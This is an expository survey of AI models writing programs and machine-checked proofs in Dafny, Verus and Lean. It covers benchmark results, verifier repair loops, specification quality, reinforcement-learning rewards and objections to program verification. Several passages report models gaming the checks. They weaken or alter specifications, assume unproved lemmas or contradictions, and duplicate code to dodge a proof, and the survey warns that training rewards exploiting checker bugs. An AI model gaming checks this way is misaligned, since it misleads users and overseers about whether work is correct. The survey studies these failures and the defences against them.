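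A model that writes its own specification can also pass verification by making the specification too weak. The broken `largest` function, for example, would pass if postcondition B were its only one. Le-Cong and colleagues therefore planted faults in each program and counted how many of the faulty versions violated the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) adds a more basic check of whether each verified specification contains a postcondition at all and whether the model has changed the code.

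## Programs and proofs that a verifier accepts

When someone else fixes the specification, a model can't pass verification by weakening it. The model has to produce a program and a proof that meet the specification, and the verifier decides whether they do. Here is the repaired `largest` function in Dafny:

```
method Largest(values: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |values| > 0
  ensures best in values
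  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |values| ==> best >= values[j]
{
  best := values[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |values|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |values|
    invariant best in values
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> best >= values[j]
  {
    if values[i] > best { best := values[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` line and the two `ensures` lines are the specification. The three `invariant` lines are proof annotations, which Dafny uses to check the program but which have no effect when it runs. The rest is ordinary code. Depending on the task, the model writes only the annotations, both the code and the annotations, or everything including the specification. *P³* (2026) sorts existing benchmarks this way, and scores differ widely among the three kinds of task.

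### The repair loop

Models rarely get a long proof right at the first attempt, so most systems let them try again with the verifier's error messages. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, describe a typical loop:

1. The model receives the specification and writes a complete Dafny file.
2. A simple program rejects the file if a given precondition or postcondition is missing or altered, or if the file contains a command such as `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof.
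3. Dafny tries to prove every obligation and lists the ones it can't prove, with their line numbers.
4. A second model looks for subtler cheating, such as a definition rewritten so that it is always true.
5. If any check fails, the first model gets the complaints, its previous attempt and a set of running notes on earlier attempts. It can try up to 20 times.

When the model starts `Largest` with `best := 0`, the invariant `best in values` fails at loop entry, as before, and Dafny's message points directly to the bug. If the model gets the code right but leaves out the third invariant, Dafny reports that it can't prove the second postcondition. It would report the same thing for a program that really does return too small a number, so the model has to work out whether to fix the code or the proof. For some failures, Dafny can also supply a counterexample.

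The verifier's error messages help a lot. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 correct Rust programs with their specifications and asked for the annotations that Verus needs. On a sample of 200 problems, the model produced an accepted proof for 20.5% with ten independent attempts and for 48.5% with ten rounds of repair using error messages. On DafnyBench, where the model also writes only annotations, Breen and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 68.5% of the programs in one attempt and 725 of 782 (92.7%) with their loop. Most of the gain came within the first five rounds.

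### The same algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean

The AlgoVeri benchmark by Zhao and colleagues poses 77 textbook algorithms as tasks in all three systems, with equivalent specifications. The model writes both the program and the proof. A second model then checks that each accepted solution uses the requested algorithm and doesn't cheat. The table shows the share of tasks whose solutions passed both checks.

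| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 43% | 12% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15 | 14% | 7% | 7% |

Dafny accepted Gemini's solutions to 56% of the tasks, but the second check mattered because some of these solutions assumed a contradiction, from which anything can be proved, and others implemented a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

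Gemini's errors differed by system. In Dafny, it fixed its syntax and type errors within the first few rounds. After that, nearly all the messages were about obligations that Dafny couldn't prove, so the model could spend the remaining rounds on the logic. Its success rate in Dafny almost tripled over the 15 rounds.

In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. Verus code has to follow Rust's rules as well as the verifier's, and Rust's integers have a fixed size, while those in specifications don't. A proof about a position in a list may therefore need an explicit conversion such as `low as int`, without which Verus rejects the file before checking the proof.

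In Lean, the model has to supply the steps that a solver fills in for Dafny and Verus, so it gets a different kind of feedback. When a step fails, Lean can show exactly what remains to be proved at that point. The model still has to find a lemma that helps, and Gemini often cited lemmas that don't exist. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) adds that Lean's feedback covers only individual steps, so the problems caused by a badly chosen plan may not appear until many steps later.

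In return for the extra work, Lean does its final check with a small core program, whereas an accepted Dafny program depends on Z3, a large solver in which researchers have found bugs. Anyone can also recheck a Lean proof from its file, while a pass in Verus is a solver's result that nobody can check outside Verus.

### Success rates with a given specification

The AlgoVeri scores are already out of date, at least for writing the proof. EasyProver, which Ganguly and colleagues built around Anthropic's Fable 5 model, settled all 77 Lean tasks. Everything up to the theorem was fixed and EasyProver could change only the proof, so its task was easier than that of the models in the table, which also wrote the program.

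The same thing happened on VeriContest, which contains about a thousand programming contest problems in Rust. In the original evaluation by Xie and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was the best of ten models at writing proofs, succeeding on 13.8% of the problems in a single attempt. Five months later, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported proofs for all 1,007 problems in the version it used. The researchers translated the programs and specifications into Lean, which produced 1,325 theorems, and agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them.

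One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number. It keeps the digits still to be processed in `cur` and the reversed part in `res`. For 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), then (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The agent's invariant is that neither number is negative and that continuing from the current pair leads to the expected answer. The agent wrote about 150 lines of Lean in roughly two minutes and needed three official checks.

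The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, though the agents could run Lean as often as they liked beforehand. To see how much the choice of system mattered, Serbanuta and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 on the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest known proofs. It solved 49, with up to ten attempts at each. The Verus proofs had been public since May, so the model may have seen some of them, but no Lean proofs of these theorems existed before. For the strongest models, the choice between Verus and Lean no longer seems to matter much on problems of this size.

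Scores on Verina, a set of 189 Lean tasks, have risen as quickly. In 2025 its creators reported a best proof score of 4.9% for a single attempt, and later that year a system from the company Harmonic proved 84.7%. By October 2026, EasyProver had settled all the tasks, in some cases by proving that the statement was false. The programs are small, however. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) gives a median length of one line for the 46 tasks that come with a reference proof and eight lines for most of the others.

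Two further results cover more code. *VeriBase* (2026) reports that an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, verified 3,835 of 4,191 programming tasks in Lean. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), an agent re-proved the lemmas of three existing verification projects, including more than 4,000 from Iris, a framework for proofs about concurrent programs. It proved between 73% and 79% of them on the first attempt. The original proofs were available, so memorization may have helped, but the agent also proved all 72 lemmas in a set that had never been proved in Lean.

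Ganguly and colleagues built a harder test because EasyProver had solved nearly all the problems in the others. They had models write Rust programs and statements about them, translated the programs into Lean, and gave EasyProver 30 minutes to prove each statement. It proved 1,054 of 2,000. They attribute the difficulty partly to details that a textbook version of the program would leave out. For example, a proof has to show that every sum fits into a 32-bit or 64-bit integer.

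But the VeriContest proofs dealt with the same details, and Serbanuta and colleagues used an adapted version of the same translation tool. The time limit is also an unlikely explanation, since nine in ten of their proofs took less than nine minutes. A more important difference may be that every VeriContest statement was known to be true, because a Verus proof already existed. Models wrote the newer statements, and some of the 943 that EasyProver left open may be false. The VeriContest agents could also consult worked examples and one another's finished proofs.

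### When the model also writes the specification

VeriContest scores specifications, code and proofs separately, as well as all three together. From English descriptions, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and a correct specification for 57.2%. It got the specification, code and proof all right for only 6.8%. Its lowest individual score was for proofs, which later models have raised to nearly 100%. Nobody has published a comparable new score for all three together.

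In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built a formal specification, a small verified program and a proof for each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified. Verifying a whole repository would be impractical, so the verified program covers only the code that the fix changes. The proof assumes stated properties of the unchanged functions that this code calls, and the researchers tested those properties by running the real functions. They then measured how often patches by Claude Opus 4.8 passed the hidden tests. The ranges below cover three verification systems.

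| What the model had | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| The issue alone | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The location of the fix | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

A specification supplied from outside raised the share of issues the model resolved by about ten points, but writing and verifying its own specification didn't help at all. In a separate test, only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit by other models. Most of those that failed covered only part of what the issue required.

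But in the same experiment, a structured specification in plain English raised the rate to 97.8%, slightly more than any of the formal ones, so the gain doesn't come from formality. The pipeline that wrote the formal specifications had access to the correct patch and the hidden tests, so those specifications probably helped by settling what a vague issue description left open.

### Training a model against the verifier

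A verifier can also help train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts, each gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score depends only on whether the verifier accepts the attempt, the model learns nothing from a hard problem on which every attempt fails. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore give credit for each obligation that the verifier can prove. A version of `Largest` that satisfies one of its two postconditions gets half the credit for postconditions. They fix the list of obligations before the model starts, so it can't earn credit by adding easy ones, such as the invariant `true`.

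A model that is rewarded for passing has a reason to cheat, so the scoring makes cheating worse than failing:

| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | -1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | -1.5 |
| Something assumed that needed proof | -2 or lower |

After training, an open 35-billion-parameter Qwen model could write verified code for 93.5% of held-out DafnyBench tasks, up from 66.1%. On SWE-Proof, its share rose from 56.3% to 100%. An otherwise identical run that rewarded only complete success reached 71.0% on DafnyBench. The final figures are somewhat too favourable because the researchers reported results for the version of the model that did best on the held-out tasks.

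The verified programs in SWE-Proof only model the repository's behaviour, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to submit a real patch alongside each proof. With help from a second model trained only to write proof annotations, the share of held-out issues it resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. Without that help, the share went from 62.4% to 68.8%, and the trend was too weak to distinguish from chance. The score in both runs also included test results for the patch, so the tests may have contributed as much to the improvement as the proofs did.

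### How proofs compare with tests

Amrollahi and colleagues tested two series of models, OpenAI's from o1 onwards and Anthropic's up to Claude Opus 4.7, on the same 20 tasks from the Verina benchmark. By April 2026, the models' code passed the tests on all or nearly all the tasks, but no model could produce a proof for more than one. The proofs were about the benchmark's reference programs, so a failed proof did not indicate a bug in the model's own code.

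They also ran all 189 Verina tasks and allowed up to 50 attempts at a proof. Opus 4.6 proved its own program correct in 15% of cases. In another 60%, the program passed its tests but the model couldn't prove it correct or incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should require proofs, partly because training for test results alone might leave models permanently bad at proving. Six months later, EasyProver settled every Verina task, so the gap came from the models and search methods of the time. Their more basic point about the limits of tests still holds.

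SWE-Proof gives a newer measure of how much tests miss. Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues, but the figure fell to 58.2% when another model searched for inputs on which those patches behaved differently from the official fix. Nearly a third of the passing patches failed this second check. As in the earlier study of SWE-bench patches, some of the differences may be harmless.

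Ma, Mikek and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close this gap. With a formal specification, requiring an accepted proof as well as passing tests lowered the success rate by less than one point. For patches written from the plain-English specification, the search for differences lowered it by almost 18 points. But these checks differ, because the proof covers the small verified program, and models judged whether the Python patch made the same change. Nobody put the patches from the formal runs through the search, so it isn't known how many would have failed it.

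Proofs also miss things that tests catch. Breen and colleagues asked their system to write code and proofs for 250 contest problems, and it verified 56.4% of them, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. They then converted the verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the contest's own tests:

| Outcome | Easy | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 32 | 6 |
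| Ran out of time | 39 | 44 |
| Ran out of memory | 4 | 2 |

None of the 127 programs gave a wrong answer, as one would hope of programs proved correct. But 89 of them were useless for the contest, because the specifications don't cover speed or memory. The conversion slows programs down, and requiring a proof also favors slow methods, since a simple algorithm is usually easier to prove correct than a fast one.

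### What a reader can skip

Earlier methods required someone to read the model's explanation of why a program works, or to compare a translation of that explanation with the original. Once a verifier has accepted a proof, nobody has to read the explanation, and the verifier doesn't use it. False statements in comments or in the chat and unfaithful explanations therefore don't affect the verifier's result.

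Using a verifier to check a model's work is reliable only if the model can't influence the check. Serbanuta and colleagues require the theorem and the translated program to be byte-for-byte identical to the versions their tools produced. They also reject any proof that relies on assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and they don't accept an agent's own report of success as evidence. The reader then needs to understand the specification and trust the tools, but doesn't need to read the proof.

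Some machine-checked proofs in mathematics are far too long for anyone to read. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a proof that Claude completed in about eleven days, with no gaps and using only the three standard axioms. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that this proof is 13 million lines long. It also describes a bug in Lean that let a short, bogus proof of the same theorem pass.

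Mechanical checking has also found errors that expert readers missed. QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) describes a famous theorem that the game theorist Robert Aumann published in 1976. A system from the company Axiom Math found that the proof relied on an assumption Aumann had stated but never proved. The economist Scott Kominers had taught the theorem dozens of times without noticing. His colleagues thought Aumann must have known that the assumption held, so this gap in the argument does not suggest that the theorem is false. Wheeler (2024), in *Article "Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof"*, relays a similar report. The mathematician Antoine Chambert-Loir found an error while helping to translate a proof into a form that a computer can check, and it was soon repaired.

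Verina is a hand-built collection of programs, each paired with a specification it was supposed to meet. Ganguly and colleagues list earlier results in which Harmonic's system proved that 160 of the 189 programs met their specifications and that 23 did not. In each of those 23 cases, the curators had overlooked a mistake in the program or the specification.

### Costs and objections

In *Are we formal proofs yet?* (2026), Arnaud Spiwack, a programmer with a doctorate in program proofs, describes building a small SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true. He wrote the specifications, and a coding agent wrote nearly all the code and proofs in the proof assistant Rocq. He was not convinced by this approach. It was much faster than writing a program and its proofs by hand, but he thinks he would have finished sooner by just writing the program. He acknowledges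 that this was a single small project.

Writing the specification took much of the time. The main invariant was about 50 lines long, and he got it wrong more than once. Each mistake meant a long wait while the agent tried to prove something false. Parts of the program, such as the code that reads the input file, had no clear specification.

Spiwack also had to watch the agent. It altered specifications, assumed lemmas it was supposed to prove, and once duplicated the entire program to avoid proving that a change was safe. Automatic checks like those in AxDafny would catch some of this, but they can't protect a specification that is still changing, because someone has to decide whether each change is legitimate. Spiwack recommends keeping the important statements apart from the proofs, so that edits to them stand out. The agent also wrote slow and clumsy code, and proving that a program's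 results are correct doesn't prevent that.

Spiwack roughly estimated that the proofs cost a hundred times as much to generate as the code, and a cheaper model gave disastrous results. The VeriContest experiments are more encouraging. Claude Haiku 4.5 proved none of the theorems it tried from a sample of ten, but its successor Haiku 5.5 proved all ten at about 50 cents each. When Serbanuta and colleagues let the inexpensive GPT-6 Luna try every theorem first and gave Opus 5.5 only the failures, the recorded cost of the whole benchmark fell from $1,792 to $643. These were contest problems with finished specifications, so the savings don't apply to writing specifications, the part of the work that took Spiwack longest.

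Programmers may also object that few people use the languages that verifiers handle best. Breen and colleagues found about 120,000 Dafny files on GitHub, compared with 400 million Python files. Translating ordinary Rust into Lean avoids this problem, but the translation tools support only part of Rust. For 27 of the VeriContest problems, the researchers first had to rewrite some of the code or specification, for instance because the tools had no model of floating-point numbers.

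Some code changes leave little to prove. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 22 tasks failed in all three verification systems. Most of the patches for those tasks only renamed or moved code, and the others changed things that preconditions and postconditions can't describe, such as internal data structures.

The case for using agents is strongest where proofs already exist. A small change to a program can break many of its proofs, and repairing them by hand is slow and tedious. Spiwack found that agents were good at making these repairs and at adding a missing lemma in another file without being asked. When the agent decided that a statement couldn't be proved, it built counterexamples that helped him find his mistake.

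## What an accepted proof leaves unproved

Spiwack noticed his mistakes because they left the agent trying to prove something false. A specification that requires too little gives no such warning, because it makes the proof easier. If postcondition B is the only one, Dafny will accept the broken `largest` function. The proof is valid but covers only half of what the user wanted, and Dafny reports success just as it does for the correct program.

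With no postcondition at all, even a body consisting only of `best := 0` would pass.

### Accepted proofs with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, argue that a single figure for "verified" programs mixes three questions:

- Does the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proved postcondition refer to a separately written specification?
- Does that specification capture what the user asked for?

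They used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun a system that Yue Li, Georg Zetzsche and Siva Somayyajula described in 2025, to show how far apart the answers can be. A model writes a program in Dafny, and a tool then converts it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of 1,640 attempts at HumanEval tasks. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, 3.4% had one that didn't refer to a separate specification, and only 1.9% had one that did. On two harder benchmarks, the share with a postcondition that referred to a separate specification was 2.7% and 2.3%.

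The system's design probably explains most of this. The example in its prompt has no postcondition, only some expected results for sample inputs. Dafny assumes these results during verification, and the program compares them with its real output when it runs. Acceptance therefore showed that the programs would finish and avoid errors such as reading outside a list, but not that they would compute the right answer. The evidence that most of them did comes instead from HumanEval's standard tests, which 92.6% of the attempts passed.

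Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that the check for a reference is also crude. The postcondition `r == 2 * x` completely specifies a function that doubles a number, but it fails the check because it doesn't name anything in a separate file. A postcondition that names a predicate passes, even if the predicate is always true. The 1.9% therefore doesn't measure the share of programs with a meaningful specification. The 94.7% is more informative, because those programs had no stated result to prove.

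Vempaty and colleagues' own system writes a separate specification for each part of a program and rejects any proof that doesn't refer to it. They ran it on two sets of Rust tasks and put the fully verified programs through hidden tests:

| Tasks | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.48%) |
| LeetCode problems from VeriContest | 1,545 | 229 (14.82%) |

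A verified program can still be wrong if its specification refers to the right things but constrains them too little. In one illustration, a predicate called `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result is not negative. A function meant to find the maximum can then return 0 for [5, 3, 7] and still pass verification.

A failed test doesn't prove that this happened. The fault could be in the translation from Dafny to Rust, the code that runs the tests, or the expected answer, and a correct program can also be too slow. When Breen and colleagues ran their verified programs on contest tests, every failure was due to time or memory. Vempaty and colleagues don't say how many of their 353 failures had each cause.

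A program that passes its tests can have a bad specification too. Of the 1,316 verified VeriContest programs that passed their tests, only 535 (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks of their specifications. The other 781 may well be correct, but their proofs don't establish that they do what the task required.

### Running a specification on right and wrong answers

People can test a specification much as they test a program. Each test pairs an input with a proposed result, and the specification should accept right results and reject wrong ones. For `largest` on [5, 3, 7], it should accept 7 and reject 100. Postcondition B accepts 100, so this test exposes the missing half. Running the broken function on the same list doesn't reveal a problem, because the function correctly returns 7. Someone testing a specification can try any wrong result, including ones the program would never produce.

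*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on this idea and illustrates it with a program that searches a sorted list. The program returns the first position of a given number, counting from 0, or -1 if the number isn't there. Each test below exposes a different faulty specification.

| Test | Right response | Faulty specification |
|---|---|---|
| The list [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | Accept the input | Requires every element to exceed the one before |
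| The list [3, 2, 3] | Reject the input | Checks only the length of the list |
| Search the longer list for 24, result -1 | Accept the result | Allows only positions in the list |
| Search the longer list for 20, result 3 | Reject the result | Allows any position that contains 20 |

A wrong program can pass if the specification allows any position containing 20. It can also pass if the specification excludes repeated elements, because the proof then doesn't cover lists like [10, 20, 20, 20, 30]. The other two faults are more likely to stop a correct program from passing, which the user at least notices.

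Verus specifications are logical formulas rather than ordinary code, so the benchmark first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the test. If Verus can prove neither, a tool compiles the specification into ordinary Rust and runs it.

The 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where participants can "hack" one another's solutions by submitting inputs designed to make them fail. A successful hack provides a valid input and a wrong answer that a real program gave. Hacks that break the rules of the problem provide invalid inputs. Tasks average about 230 tests each, and a specification must pass them all.

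| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications didn't compile. The gap between the columns shows how much a benchmark would miss if it tested specifications only on right answers. While working, the agents could test their specifications on three examples that should be accepted but none that should be rejected, which may have made weak specifications more likely.

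Some specifications accepted pairs of numbers with a common factor, which the task ruled out. Others were too strict. For one problem, Gemini wrote a complicated postcondition that rejected valid answers, while Opus solved it with a simpler one.

GPT-5.3 Codex could often write a correct program for a task it specified wrongly. Agarwal and colleagues had its attempts at ordinary code for 187 of the tasks it specified wrongly, and it had solved 153 of them in Python. The comparison is a little unfair, since models have seen far more Python than Verus, but it suggests many of the specification errors didn't come from misunderstanding the problem.

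Running a specification against tests is more reliable than asking a model to review it. GPT-5.3 Codex reviewed 191 of its own specifications that had compiled but failed a test, and it marked 49 of them correct. Tests can't rule out every error, though, and these tasks are short contest problems whose right answers are already known. For a new program, someone has to come up with the wrong answers that the specification should reject.

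### Statements that compile but mean something else

Lean checks that a statement is well formed, but it can't check that the statement means the same as the English sentence it is supposed to translate. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean, without proving them. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations, but only 57.7% also passed a check by two models, GPT-5.2 itself and Gemini 2.5 Pro, that their meaning matched the original.

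Those judges were sometimes too strict, so three people reviewed all 67 translations that compiled but failed. At least two of the three confirmed that 54 were wrong, and these account for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between the two figures.

One textbook statement says that a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. The textbook assumes that the matrices have inverses. In Lean's mathematical library, the inverse operation accepts every matrix and returns the zero matrix when there is no true inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions without containing the identity, so the Lean statement is false. Like Gemini with `IsEmpty`, the agent relied on the familiar meaning of a name instead of its definition. One of the three reviewers gave this translation full marks.

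Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 write more statements that compiled, but many of the additional ones had the wrong meaning. Without any tools, the model produced 54 translations that compiled, and the judges accepted 45. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but were rejected rose from 9 to 76. An agent that revises a statement until it compiles can change what the statement means.

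Newer models make far fewer of these errors. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, working without tools, wrote translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the statements, respectively. GPT-5.2, now the only judge, rejected 54 of these translations, but a closer review found that only four were wrong. In nine cases where GPT-5.2 had graded two translations of one statement differently, Lean proved the two translations equivalent.

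The true number of errors is probably higher than four. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the reviewers were models, including Opus 5.5, which had missed about one error in six on earlier examples. Both translating models may also have seen the textbooks in training, but the improvement still looks real.

Textbook statements are also unusually precise, while a request for a program often leaves open what the program should do in some cases. A better translator can't settle those cases, because someone still has to decide them.

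### The trusted base

Even a proof of exactly the right statement depends on its trusted base, which includes the axioms and the checker. Contradictory axioms would make every statement provable. Lean's checker is a small program called the kernel. According to Lean (2026), the kernel has several independent versions, in languages including Rust and Lean itself, and a public site hosts them. Trail of Bits reports that the bug behind its bogus proof affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and that the developers have since patched it.

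Proof assistants have mostly served people who wanted to know whether their proofs were right. Training that rewards a model for getting proofs accepted also rewards it for exploiting any weakness it finds in the kernel or the much larger system around it. People who use such a model can reduce the risk by specifying the theorem themselves and checking the finished proof with a separate kernel.

A proof about a program's source code wouldn't protect users from errors that the compiler introduces. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others.

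One of the compilers was CompCert, most of which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the programs it compiles. Its first serious bug involved this function:

```
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

A function that compares -1 with `1 && x` should return 1, because `1 && x` is either 0 or 1 and -1 is always smaller. CompCert produced code that returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part of the compiler that first reads the program, which the proof didn't cover at the time. Partly in response, the main developer extended the proof to cover the conversions between number types that had gone wrong.

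Two other bugs came from an incomplete description of the processor. On PowerPC chips, a certain instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, and CompCert's formal model of the chip left out that limit. The proof was correct for the chip in the model, but the compiler could generate an instruction that the real chip doesn't have. The assembler, which converts instructions to binary code, caught the error.

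The proved parts did much better. Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle stage, which optimises the program, but they found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only one in which Csmith could not find a case of wrong code. Random tests can't show that a compiler has no bugs, but the same tests had quickly found bugs in the others.

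CompCert could still fail to produce any code. A commenter on Regehr's *Trust, But Verify* who worked on the compiler reports that Csmith found missing cases in a later version, and that these made the compiler stop with an internal error. This resembles the difference between partial and total correctness, since a compiler that stops without output hasn't produced a wrong program.

Testing of an AI-written library gave a similar result. A team of AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original. That theorem would also hold if both functions left the data unchanged, so the project includes further proofs about the compression format. The new library also passed a test suite. In April 2026, kirancodes removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the code with more than 105 million automatically generated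 inputs, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*.

The agent found two bugs, both outside the code that the proofs cover. One was in the library's ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the size given in the file without checking it, and could try to allocate more memory than the machine had. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every running Lean program. A size calculation could overflow, so the program received a tiny buffer and then wrote past its end. The runtime is part of the trusted base of every compiled Lean program, whatever has been proved about that program.

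Sometimes the proved program isn't the one that people run. Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what, has a proved model in Lean and a production version in Rust about ten times the size. According to de Moura, Lean's chief architect, the developers compare the two on about 100 million random inputs every night, and they don't release a version unless the model, the proofs and these tests are up to date. The proofs cover every input to the model, but whether the production code matches the model is only tested.

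This kind of comparison works only if the two versions rarely make the same mistake. The missile programs that Ron and colleagues collected often made the same mistakes, but Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. They suggest that most compiler bugs arise in stages that work on an internal form of the program, which differs from one compiler to another. If so, independently written proof-checker kernels should also be a useful check on one another, although nobody has measured this.

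The rest of the trusted base is the physical machine and its surroundings. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, notes that programmers normally assume the hardware, operating system and compiler work, and don't plan for overheating or melted components. Someone who verifies a security design usually assumes nobody can break the encryption. Paulson advises dealing with every such assumption somehow, though not necessarily by formal proof.

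### Whether a proof can apply to a physical machine

In a 1988 article, republished as *Program Verification* (Fetzer 2001), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that program verification is impossible in principle. He reasoned that a proof concerns abstract objects, such as algorithms and formulas, while a running program is part of a physical process, whose behavior can be known only through experience. He called it a category error to treat a proof about the abstract program as a guarantee about the running one.

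One target was Hoare, who wrote that once people have proved the program, its compiler and the hardware correct, they will be able to predict the results "with a confidence limited only by the reliability of the electronics" (quoted in the University at Buffalo's *Philosophy of Computer Science*). The claim is strong, but it already makes an exception for physical failure.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers in the field (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989) replied that Fetzer's article was "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They wrote that the goal of verification had never been an absolute guarantee about hardware, and that his argument would count equally against any analysis of a program's text, including most of theoretical computer science. They also pointed to work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware.

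Fetzer answered in the same issue that those are physical things too. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to them but isn't conclusive. He objected to pursuing verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program performs, but denied having called it useless.

With that concession, the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. McCarthy (1989), in *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, defended verification against Fetzer while listing what can still go wrong with a verified program, such as a fault in the machine, its manual or the compiler. A proof supports the claim that a program meets its specification if the trusted base works as described. Fetzer is right that no proof can establish that condition for a physical machine. But tests can't establish it conclusively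 either, because a machine that passed yesterday may fail tomorrow. The CompCert result is still a practical reason to want proofs, since they seem to have removed a whole class of bugs that the other compilers had.

A short argument in *Fetzer* (Ladkin 2019) also refutes Fetzer's literal claim that verification is impossible. If a specification is logically equivalent to "true", every program meets it, including one running on real hardware, and the proof takes a single step. The argument works only because the specification requires nothing, much like the specifications with missing postconditions in the HumanEval experiment.

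### Readers, changing programs and informal requirements

An earlier attack was more about how people come to believe things than about logic. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that a written proof is only a step towards confidence in a theorem. Mathematicians explain the proof to colleagues, find mistakes, simplify it and use the result elsewhere, and they come to trust a theorem that survives this process. Proofs about programs are long and dull, so nobody will read them or put them through the same process.

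"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" describes a programmer who puts a 300-line program into an automatic verifier and returns hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would still not know how reliable or safe the program is, or what happens outside its limits. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis didn't expect anyone to face this situation because, in their view, any real program has faults and the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

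That prediction was wrong. Verifiers now accept proofs of useful programs, and models write many of those proofs in minutes. The argument about unread proofs is also much weaker now, because a small checker can check every step, however tedious the proof. People still need reasons to trust the checker and the specification. Those reasons come partly from the kind of social process that De Millo and colleagues described, such as outsiders attacking a verified library and publishing what they find.

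Another objection was that real programs keep changing. The payroll of the French railways had more than 3,000 pay rates, and a change to a single line could invalidate a proof that had taken years. This objection is also weaker now that proofs take less work, since Spiwack found that repairing proofs is one of the things agents do best. De Millo and colleagues also considered user interfaces and error messages unverifiable by nature, and by one estimate these make up over half of the code in production systems. Little of the models' recent work with verifiers deals with such code.

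They also warned that people who believe a program can't fail will remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected none. The bug in Lean's runtime shows why a verified program may still need to handle such errors.

Leslie Lamport replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1979), and later wrote that the paper had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. In his view, it offered a choice between sensible engineering with no verification and an unrealistic version of verification that only the most naive supporters defended, though he admitted there were quite a few of them. Another letter, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979), separated implementation errors from specification errors. A proof can exclude implementation errors even if the specification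 still needs other checks.

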